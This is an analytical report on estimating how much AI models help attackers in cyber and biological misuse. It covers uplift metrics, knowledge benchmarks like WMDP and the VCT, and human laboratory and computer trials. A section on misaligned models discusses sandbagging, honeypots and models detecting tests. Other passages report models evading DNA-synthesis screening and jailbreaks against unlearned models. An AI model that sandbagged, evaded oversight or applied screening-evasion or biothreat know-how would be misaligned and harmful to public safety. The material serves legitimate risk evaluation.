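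Some of that increase comes from extra attempts. For people with bachelor's degrees, Righetti raises the laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% and doubles the share who would try in a given year, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Holding attempts fixed would leave out just over half of the added risk from this group. Both the doubling and the alternative assumption, that no more people would try if a model made an attack easier, are judgements rather than measurements.

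In cybercrime, where attacks are common, there is even less reason to assume that AI leaves the number of attempts unchanged. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) separates three effects. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attacks, which is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes. Target uplift, for which the paper has no simple formula, is the ability to go after larger or better defended victims. Across the paper's nine scenarios, no single factor dominated, and volume rose most for phishing and data breaches. Human experts estimated uplift for only one scenario, and language models playing experts estimated it for the rest, so the results are weak evidence of how large each effect is. The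 paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

### A three-step example

In a hypothetical attack with three steps, the first two need knowledge and the last needs manual skill. Without a model, an attacker has a 0.5 chance of completing each knowledge step and a 0.1 chance of completing the hands-on step, so the chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.5%. If a model raises the chance for each knowledge step to 0.95 but doesn't help with the hands-on step, the overall chance becomes 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1, or about 9.0%.

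If 40 people attempted this attack every year, the model's help would raise the expected number of successes from 1.0 to 3.6. If each success did $10 million in damage, the added expected harm would be about $26 million a year. Even a model with perfect answers could not raise the chance of success above 10%, because the hands-on step would still fail nine times out of ten.

The example also shows why barriers should not be assessed one at a time. Suppose that better equipment doubles the chance of completing the hands-on step to 0.2. This adds 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance of success without the model and 9.0 with it. The experts Righetti interviewed similarly said that no single barrier blocks every attempt at bioterrorism, and that removing several can multiply the risk.

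Real chains are harder to calculate because each step's probability has to describe people who have already completed the earlier steps, and those people are likely to be more capable than average. Righetti gives the example of a protocol with 14 hard steps and a 3% error rate per step, a figure taken from surgery. Multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent gives a 65% chance of success. This is probably too low, because a surgeon who has just succeeded ten times is likely to be more skilled than average.

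Some steps can also be completed in more than one way. If the invented hands-on step had two independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19, and the whole attack would succeed about 17% of the time. Anterola and colleagues argue that there is more than one way to acquire a biological agent and more than one way to deliver it, so a calculation that allows only one route understates the risk. They also think physical barriers offer only temporary reassurance, because laboratory automation and biological design tools are already weakening them.

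### Relative and absolute uplift

In the invented example, the model multiplies the chance of success by 3.6 (the relative uplift) and adds 6.5 percentage points (the absolute uplift). The hands-on step limits only the absolute uplift. If that step's chance of success were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the model would still multiply the overall chance by 3.6 but would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

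Expected harm depends on the absolute success rate, so a ratio is of little use without the baseline. Ratios also make help for weak actors look more dramatic. Adding ten percentage points to the success rate is an elevenfold improvement for a group that starts at 1% but only a 1.5-fold improvement for one that starts at 20%, although the expected harm per attempt rises by the same amount.

Converting between the two can change how we interpret a result. The Cambridge trial found no benefit from the models, but its confidence interval includes a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. Righetti treats a gain of that size, roughly ten percentage points, as a serious danger, though for a different task and over three months instead of eight weeks.

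Relative uplift can't be used if nobody succeeds without the model. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If none of them do this today, there is no baseline to multiply, and an analyst has to estimate the new level of risk directly.

### A framework for measuring harmful uplift

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes harmful capability uplift as a core safety metric. This uplift is the gain in a person's ability to cause harm over what conventional tools allow. The paper's main measure, U, is the performance of people who have the model divided by the performance of people who don't. A U of 1 means the model gives no help, and a U of 5 means people perform five times as well with it.

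They prefer a ratio partly because it has no units, which lets researchers compare studies that score performance differently. But these comparisons can mislead, because doubling the share of people who complete an attack doubles the expected harm from a fixed number of attempts, while doubling the marks that judges give a written plan may raise expected harm by far less or far more.

When people without the model score zero, U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has created a new capability, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, though, a score of zero may be due to chance. If the true success rate were 1%, a group of 76 people would have no successes about 47% of the time, and a single success in the group with the model would then count as infinite uplift.

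Vaccaro and colleagues' review of existing research lists nine entries from public studies, most of them by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One is about cybersecurity, and the rest are about biological, chemical or related weapons. Four entries give no sample size, and four give no data from which to calculate a ratio. Only an OpenAI study with 100 participants made its data available. It found a U of 1.15, and a study of 15 teams planning biological attacks found 0.94, but neither result was statistically significant. They conclude that the studies are too small and too inconsistent to compare properly. The review came out just before the results of the Cambridge trial, which was larger than any study in the review that stated its sample size.

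Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a design with at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Testing the model alone helps explain the other results. If people with the model do no better than the model alone, they may simply be passing on its answers. If they do worse, as novices often did in the computer-based biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, the users are making the model less effective, and more practice or a better interface could raise uplift without any change to the model. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to specify, and where possible vary, the users' training, the tools around the model and the amount of computing it can use.

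On statistics, they treat a missed danger as worse than a false alarm, which reverses a common priority in behavioural science. They recommend that a study have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also recommend that a null result come with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out an effect of a specified size. This advice is sound, but their example of a smallest effect worth detecting, a U of 5, is too high for many purposes. A group that already succeeds more than 20% of the time cannot improve fivefold, and the roughly fourfold gain in the trial by Zhang and colleagues would fall below that threshold.

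Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether harmless proxy tasks are a good guide to dangerous ones by describing tasks on shared dimensions, such as the expertise and materials they require, and testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. They propose that a proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on those other tasks, which could still leave nearly three quarters unexplained. Evaluators must also extrapolate from the safe tasks to the dangerous one, and nobody can check that step directly.

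Large human trials take months, so under the framework evaluators would forecast a new model's uplift from benchmark scores and run human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. There is not yet enough data to make these forecasts well. The review contains only nine values of U, across four kinds of task.

### Where a model differs from a software flaw

CVSS can give a flaw a stable base score because the flawed code stays the same until someone changes it, but a model's measured ability depends on elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a 2024 case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory bug, in an initial test. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises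 its work, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts.

Exploits for a flaw also improve over time, so the difference is partly one of degree. But security analysts can agree on what the flaw is even as the exploits change. The nearest equivalent for a model is a fixed test setup. Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that specifies the software used to run the test and a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. They do so because success on a simulated 32-step network attack rose as testers allowed more tokens and showed no sign of levelling off. A fixed budget makes models comparable, but an attacker with more money can exceed it.

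Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on ability but not an upper one. For misuse, this limit is less serious than it sounds, because testers only have to discover more than attackers could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. Testers also have an advantage over attackers because they can work with versions that have no safeguards, but they lose much of it if the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are published or stolen.

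A flaw also affects a particular product and gives an attacker particular powers, whereas one model can help with phishing, malware and virology. A model therefore has no single uplift, even within one field. In the Anthropic studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, Claude Opus 4 had a U of 2.5 for drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon and 1.82 for a virus reconstruction task. A full assessment would need a separate estimate for each combination of actor, target and method, but developers can test only a few.

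Evaluations that concentrate on the most alarming task could miss much of the harm. In an illustrative calculation by Anterola and colleagues, low-skilled, high-volume crime such as phishing accounts for about 73% of the added annual cyber damage from a highly capable public model. The percentage rests on their own assumptions and is not a finding, but the calculation shows how frequent small attacks could cause more total damage than the sophisticated intrusions that capability thresholds describe.

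Unlike a CVSS base score, uplift has to be measured against a baseline. A flaw keeps its base score even if the same server has ten others that are easier to exploit, but a model's uplift shrinks as the alternatives improve. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a fixed historical baseline from a marginal one, which counts only what a model adds to everything already available. When that report came out in June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that existing tools, including rival models, did not. The same model could therefore provide substantial uplift by Anthropic's standard and none by Meta's.

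A developer that uses a fixed baseline may have to restrict a model whose abilities are already freely available elsewhere, while a marginal baseline allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose five successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the previous model. None would come close to a twofold threshold on its own, but together they would multiply the chance by about 2.5. Reporting uplift against both baselines would reveal the creep but would require a larger trial. In biology, it may be difficult to set any credible baseline. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) attributed this to uncertain data and the role of tacit knowledge in laboratory work.

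Security teams can usually patch an exploited flaw, which removes something nobody wanted, but restricting a model's knowledge of biology may also take away help with drug discovery. A developer can withdraw a model that it hosts or add safeguards to it, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Some harms are also irreversible. Patching doesn't recover stolen data either, but fixing a model would not stop a pathogen that had already started to spread. Waiting for recorded misuse, as a team does when it patches only the flaws in KEV, is therefore a much worse strategy for catastrophic harms, where there may be little or no misuse data before the first disaster.

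### When the model is the actor

When a person instructs an AI agent to carry out an attack, that is still misuse. The person has chosen the target, and a tester can ask what they could have done without the agent. But the number of attempts becomes harder to predict. Anterola and colleagues point out that when agents attack at machine speed, the volume may depend on the AI's capabilities rather than the number of attackers.

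If a model pursues a harmful goal that nobody gave it, there is no user to uplift, so evaluators can no longer compare people with and without the model, and the model-alone condition becomes the main capability test. The baseline for that model is zero, because without it there would be no attempts. The added expected harm is then the number of attempts the model would make, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success would cause.

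The number of attempts now depends on the model's propensities (what it tends to do when it has the opportunity), how many copies are running, and what they can access. Data on human attackers, the closest AI counterpart to what EPSS uses, would not help estimate that number. Barnett and Thiergart argue that researchers lack even a theoretical method for measuring propensities reliably.

Elicitation also becomes harder. When the threat is human misuse, testers have to elicit more from a model than an attacker could. When the threat is a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended, they would have to elicit everything the model could use on its own behalf. Such a model might also sandbag (deliberately do badly on the test). Training it on examples of the task can counter this where people already know how to do the task, but Barnett and Thiergart note that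 nobody can supply examples of an attack no human has thought of.

Testers can instead set up a honeypot, a situation in which the model appears to have a chance to cause harm undetected. Like the decoy machines that feed EPSS, a honeypot records attempts. But decoy machines are exposed to attackers who are already active on the internet, whereas testers have to guess which situations would lead the model to attempt harm. An attempt reveals a dangerous propensity, but a model that makes no attempt may be safe or may have detected the test.

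## What do knowledge tests show about a model's danger?

WMDP and the VCT are two of the most widely used knowledge tests, but they ask about very different things.

### A quiz on dangerous subjects

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in March 2024, is a set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to make. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that academics and technical consultants first worked out how a model might help with each kind of attack, then wrote questions that an attacker might face along the way. They could not publish the most hazardous information, so they asked about nearby topics or separate components. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the version in the conference paper has 3,668.

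The researchers counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the model had no opportunity to refuse. Yi-34B, an open model of the time, scored 76.3% on biology and 45.8% on cybersecurity, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The researchers had also removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and they used these to check whether the public questions were a fair substitute. Two models got similar scores on both sets. The scores still matched after "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, which cut Yi-34B's biology score to 30.9%. This is good evidence that WMDP tracks more sensitive knowledge, but both sets test only what a model knows. Li and colleagues accept that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon.

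Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, compare many of WMDP's questions to a science quiz. They suggest this is because its makers designed it to help researchers develop unlearning methods, not to measure practical laboratory knowledge.

### Troubleshooting in writing

Questions in the VCT, a 2025 test, describe an experiment that has gone wrong, often with an image, and ask what caused the problem or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own experiments. Other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with images. The 279-question version dates from July 2026.

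A single mistake among a question's four to ten statements loses the whole mark. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the rest, will get the whole question right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶), while someone who is right 90% of the time will do so 53% of the time. A model can therefore score twice as high as an expert while being only moderately more accurate on each statement.

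SecureBio gave virologists questions in their self-reported specialties and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, but on the whole test, so the two scores are not directly comparable. In a fairer comparison, which used only the questions each expert answered, o3 outscored 94% of experts.

The answer key consists of answers that a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that leading models are surprisingly good at finding the expert consensus, possibly because they have learned from the writings of many specialists. This skill would make a model a useful adviser, but the consensus can be wrong. SecureBio found a few cases in which models' answers consistently differed from the key, and it is unsure how to measure progress once experts' answers are no longer a reliable standard.

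Scores have kept rising. SecureBio ran all the tests below except the last, which Anthropic ran. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Model | VCT score | Experts outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (tested April 2026) | 52.0% | All |
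| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | About 54% | All |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 58% | Not reported |

Small differences between models' scores mean little. When Anthropic updated its software for running the VCT, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Scores from different companies are even harder to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) found that three model reports all used variations of the VCT but gave different details about them.

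Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real risk than WMDP. They also contrast it with ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. An attacker could just read the correct protocol. The VCT tests judgement about real failures, which is hard to look up and usually learned from experienced colleagues. But it covers only what a colleague could put into words, not the physical side of tacit knowledge.

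### What a high score cannot show

In a VCT question, an expert has already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant details and listed the possible answers. A beginner would have to do this alone. More than two thirds of the original questions include an image, yet 40% of participants in the Cambridge laboratory trial never uploaded one, according to METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Even people with scientific training can struggle to ask the right questions. When Anthropic had its own STEM fellows try to get dangerous help from Mythos 5.1, the fellows found they needed their expertise to phrase queries usefully.

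SecureBio replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where only an expert could help, and that the VCT covers the problems the beginner would meet there. This is plausible, but the VCT does not test whether beginners get that far.

A score also does not show whether the user would recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic's red teamers found that Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and gave guesses as figures for yields and doses. Its answers also played down real obstacles until someone challenged them. A mistake like that could ruin weeks of laboratory work but would lose only one mark on a test.

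Practical obstacles remain even when a model's advice is good. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The counterargument is that many people already have access to one. The risk estimate depends partly on how much of an obstacle laboratory access is, which can't be determined from a model's answers about virology.

### Saturation and contamination

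A test is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the models of interest. By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP largely saturated because models were approaching a perfect score. Models could still score higher on the VCT, even though it no longer works as an early warning.

SecureBio's newer tests have the same problem. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers viruses that experts consider especially likely candidates for misuse. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, all 13 open-weight models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while the median human expert scored below 31%. The top five models scored within one percentage point of each other.

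Harder questions can restore some of the differences in scores that a saturated test no longer shows. World-Class Biology asks for written answers that draw on knowledge few specialists have. PhD-level biologists averaged under 14%, Beam scored 37.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. But a beginner trying to reproduce a known pathogen may not need that knowledge. The test is more relevant to experts attempting something new, so replacing a saturated test with a harder one can change which threat the evaluation measures.

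Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions, or close copies of them, during training and can therefore score well from memory. WMDP is particularly exposed because its questions and answers are online. The VCT excluded questions whose answers were easy to find on the web, but those answers can become easier to find as people publish more. One remedy is to keep writing new questions. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar approach for cyberattacks, in which OpenAI built a test from software flaws found in the previous three months.

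Contamination makes high scores less trustworthy but does little to undermine low ones. If anything, a low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks the knowledge when the model has already seen the answers.

### When is a low score reassuring?

One defence of knowledge tests is their speed. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the Cambridge trial was running. But knowledge tests are not always cheap to create. METR estimates that the VCT cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, the set of biology tests that includes ProtocolQA, $2.9 million, while the trial cost $1.9 million. Reusing the questions on each new model saves money, but METR points out that models now beat most new tests within months, which makes the annual costs of tests and trials more similar.

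The stronger defence of knowledge tests is that a low score can help rule out danger, even though a high score cannot establish it. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, ten could give a beginner serious help with a weapon. Nine of those ten score high on a knowledge test, and so do half of the other 90, since knowledge alone does not make a model dangerous. Nine of the 54 high scorers are therefore dangerous, so a high score raises the probability of danger from 10% to 17%. Only one of the 46 low scorers is dangerous, so a low score cuts the probability to 2%.

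A low score is reassuring only if elicitation is good. If poor prompting causes four of the ten dangerous models to score low, four of the 49 low scorers (8%) will be dangerous, and a low score will provide hardly any reassurance.

Refusals are a common cause of misleadingly low scores. In tests that SecureBio reported in 2026, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the HPCT questions. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, the model cannot score above 10%, however much it knows. They can leave out the refused questions, but the remaining ones may be easier. They can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, as the WMDP paper did. This avoids refusals but does not let the model reason before it answers.

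Simple formatting problems can also lower a score, though they are easier to detect than sandbagging would be. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an answer template that contained a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign, and the marking software treated their otherwise clear answers as missing until the testers corrected for it.

Even an accurate low score is reassuring only if the missing knowledge is necessary for the attack and hard to get elsewhere. Li and colleagues say that some of the biology in WMDP is readily available online, even to people with little skill. A model that hasn't memorised this material might therefore still help an attacker by searching the web for it. If the model's weights are public, an attacker could also train it on the missing material.

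Li and colleagues tested whether an automated jailbreak could recover unlearned knowledge. It got the original Yi-34B to answer in fewer than 50 steps but drew only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. That is encouraging, but they tried only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and the test did not involve retraining the model.

Scoring below experts is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because the attacker of most concern may be a beginner. On a question with six statements, a model that judged each one correctly 70% of the time would get full marks only about 12% of the time. That is roughly half the experts' average, yet the model's advice could still be much better than a beginner's guesses. A low score also applies only to the subjects tested, so a poor VCT result is little evidence about malware, chemical weapons, or specialised biological design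 tools that an attacker might use alongside a chatbot.

The inference therefore works best when testers use a version of the model without safeguards, give it the tools an attacker would have, and ask about knowledge that the attack requires. Few leading models still score low enough for the inference to apply. According to METR, companies could until recently use below-expert scores to help rule out risks, but models now outperform experts on most biology tests. The inference is more useful for smaller models, or for models whose developers have removed hazardous material from the training data.

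### Do knowledge scores predict performance on tasks?

The *Beam Model Technical Report* allows a rough comparison across the 13 open-weight models, although Reflection, Beam's developer, did not design it to measure the correlation. Besides the text-only VCT, each model attempted two tasks as an agent. One was to divide a DNA sequence into fragments that a laboratory could reassemble, and the other was to get sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Software graded the first task, and a panel of AI models graded the second. No one made the DNA in either task.

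Beam tied for third on the VCT and came first on the HPCT, but was eleventh on both agent tasks. Kimi K3 scored 1.6 points below Beam on the VCT but had the best screening result, 46.2% against Beam's 27.9%. GLM-5.2, however, led the VCT and passed every fragment-design attempt it completed.

Beam's low screening score seems to reflect inconsistency more than a lack of ability. When the testers counted only the best of its three attempts at each sequence, its score rose to 51.6%, the fifth highest. An attacker who could recognise a good attempt might get results better than Beam's average.

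These rankings are uncertain. The text-only VCT has 107 questions, so Beam was fewer than five questions behind the leader, and each agent task used only ten sequences. The models' knowledge scores were also so similar that, even if they were only weakly related to agent-task results, large differences in knowledge could still matter.

SecureBio's tests also show that leading models have passed expert level in both knowledge and computer tasks, though one does not reliably predict which leading model will be best at the other. GPT-5.5 had the highest VCT score of any model SecureBio had tested at the time but did not set a record on any of three agent tasks, partly because of simple errors such as bad indentation in a script. GPT-5.6 Sol set records on three of four knowledge tests and matched or beat every other model at reproducing published biology software. In SecureBio's *How frontier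 AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested outperformed the median human expert on all the tasks. METR observes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across subjects, so a knowledge test could seem predictive only because newer models are better at almost everything.

The relationship is weaker still when beginners use the models. Reflection gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Both models had scored about twice as high as the median expert on the HPCT, but 17 of the 20 plans scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Beam also refuses more high-risk biology requests than Kimi K3, so even a clearer difference between the groups might have come from Beam's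 safeguards rather than its knowledge.

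## What counts as usable help in biology and chemistry?

Help can fail at several stages between a correct answer and a finished product, and success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next.

| Level of help | What the user gains | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | True answers about the subject | Knowledge tests |
| A coherent plan | Steps that fit together and would work in skilled hands | Experts grade a written plan |
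| A plan a novice can follow | Steps that a beginner can start without an expert's explanation | Beginners try to carry it out |
| Recovery from failure | A way to find out what went wrong and fix it | A trial long enough for things to go wrong |
| Completed physical work | The finished material | A laboratory checks the product |

Baking bread involves the same levels. "Very hot water kills yeast" is a correct fact, and a recipe is a coherent plan. But someone who has never felt elastic dough will find it hard to follow a recipe that says to knead the dough until it is elastic. If the dough doesn't rise, the baker has to work out whether the yeast was dead or the kitchen was too cold.

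Recovery also requires deciding what to try next, which most tests leave out. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, tests whether AI agents can choose the next step from the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert could supply such a hint, but a beginner probably couldn't. The result is preliminary because each agent attempted each task only once.

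Real results are also messier than most test questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw data, because the charts and images in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity that laboratory workers face every day.

### How much does tacit knowledge still protect?

Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) illustrates tacit knowledge, which written instructions do not convey, with a dispute between physicists in Moscow and the West in the 1980s and 1990s. Laboratories in the United States and Britain could not reproduce the Russians' measurements of sapphire's quality, which led to mistrust. Western physicists succeeded only after working alongside the Russian team.

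Jia and colleagues describe three kinds of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that experts could write down but usually don't. Somatic knowledge is muscle memory, and communal knowledge is spread across a team. A language model can probably help most with the weak kind, by explaining what a published method leaves out. It can describe a hand movement, but the user still has to practise it.

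Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge an attacker needs. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) asks whether AI lowers the tacit knowledge barrier or only makes explicit knowledge easier to get.

According to Jia and colleagues, people can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that misuse needs only the easier skills, noting that training material is widely available, that many procedures tolerate mistakes, and that US institutions awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in 2022.

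Many people can learn laboratory skills, as the number of degrees shows, but most of those graduates had teachers to correct them, which someone working in secret would not have. It is also hard to test publicly whether the simplest route needs only basic skills, because a realistic test would be dangerous.

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) similarly argues that people overstate the barrier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also cites evidence that leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance is a coherent plan, perhaps one a novice could follow, but it does not show that a novice has carried it out.

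Robots could make some manual skill unnecessary. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three experiments in which a liquid-handling robot followed instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Another system grew cells about as well as people did by hand. An attacker would still need to obtain the equipment, keep it supplied and deal with its faults.

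### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The Cambridge trial is the largest public test of whether models help beginners complete physical work in biology. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Everyone received safety training and four hours of practice with AI, but no teaching in laboratory methods, before the researchers randomly split them into groups with and without access to models. The researchers gave them goals instead of instructions, and they had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from checked the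 results.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA into small circles called plasmids, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five in the group without models (6.6%).

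The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time. The value is high because the group with models did slightly worse. It is not the probability that the models had no effect.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
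| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02), and the successful ones typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). However, the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, so one was more likely to look significant by chance.

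Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into smaller steps. More people completed each step with models than without, except for the final step of assembling DNA. Depending on the task, the researchers estimated a probability of 81% to 96% that models helped people get further. The 21 steps where more people succeeded with models are weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones.

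Models seem to have helped people begin. In the DNA task, participants with models requested materials sooner, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate as the internet group. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells. Between weeks 2 and 8, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

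### What the null result rules out

The trial rules out both the gain of 21.6 percentage points it was designed to detect and the 15-point gain that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9.

The interval for the difference excludes the ten-point gain that Righetti treats as a serious danger. The interval for the ratio reaches 2.6, and 2.6 times the internet group's 6.6% is about 17%, but a ratio that high is plausible mainly if that group's true rate was lower than 6.6%.

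A doubling of the success rate remains possible, since the trial was too small to detect one reliably. It had a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants can change a result based on so few successes.

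Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more useful for planning the next trial than for drawing conclusions from this one.

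The null result also applies only to this setting, in which participants had an equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately rather than as one project. An attacker would have more to do but might also have more than eight weeks, a better model or some training.

Even a large effect in a future trial would not imply an equally large increase in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

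### Large gains at the computer

Zhang and colleagues tested models from the same period on eight sets of biology tasks that people could do entirely at a computer. Ten participants without a science or engineering background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, mostly did one longer task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

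Participants with models did better on seven of the eight sets. They scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1% for those without models and 22.2% for experts using the internet. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the corresponding scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%. The largest gain was on a DNA-fragment design task, where the average score rose from 16.7% to 77.8%.

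The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the probability. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. That is a large gain, but participants with models still got more than four in five answers wrong by this measure.

The exception was a long virology design task, where people without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. Every participant had the published paper that described the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed one of the models' main advantages, because participants didn't need to search the literature. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

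Nearly 90% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. Some had experience testing language models, so other beginners might have had more trouble. The written-test results come from only ten people, who knew when they had AI help. Knowing this could have affected their effort, though it is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in scores.

### How both results can be true

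On a computer-based task, a user can often succeed by copying a good answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model working alone scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test, while people using models scored 25.3%. Those participants could have scored much higher just by passing on more of what the models told them. In the laboratory, participants had to turn the advice into living cells and working DNA, and a mistake at any stage could ruin the sample.

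Part of the gap also comes from the bad advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts. They looked more closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose fragments that would fit together and then assemble them by hand. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were correct. According to laboratory notebooks, only 33 people used the right fragments in their final attempt, and four of those used the wrong assembly method.

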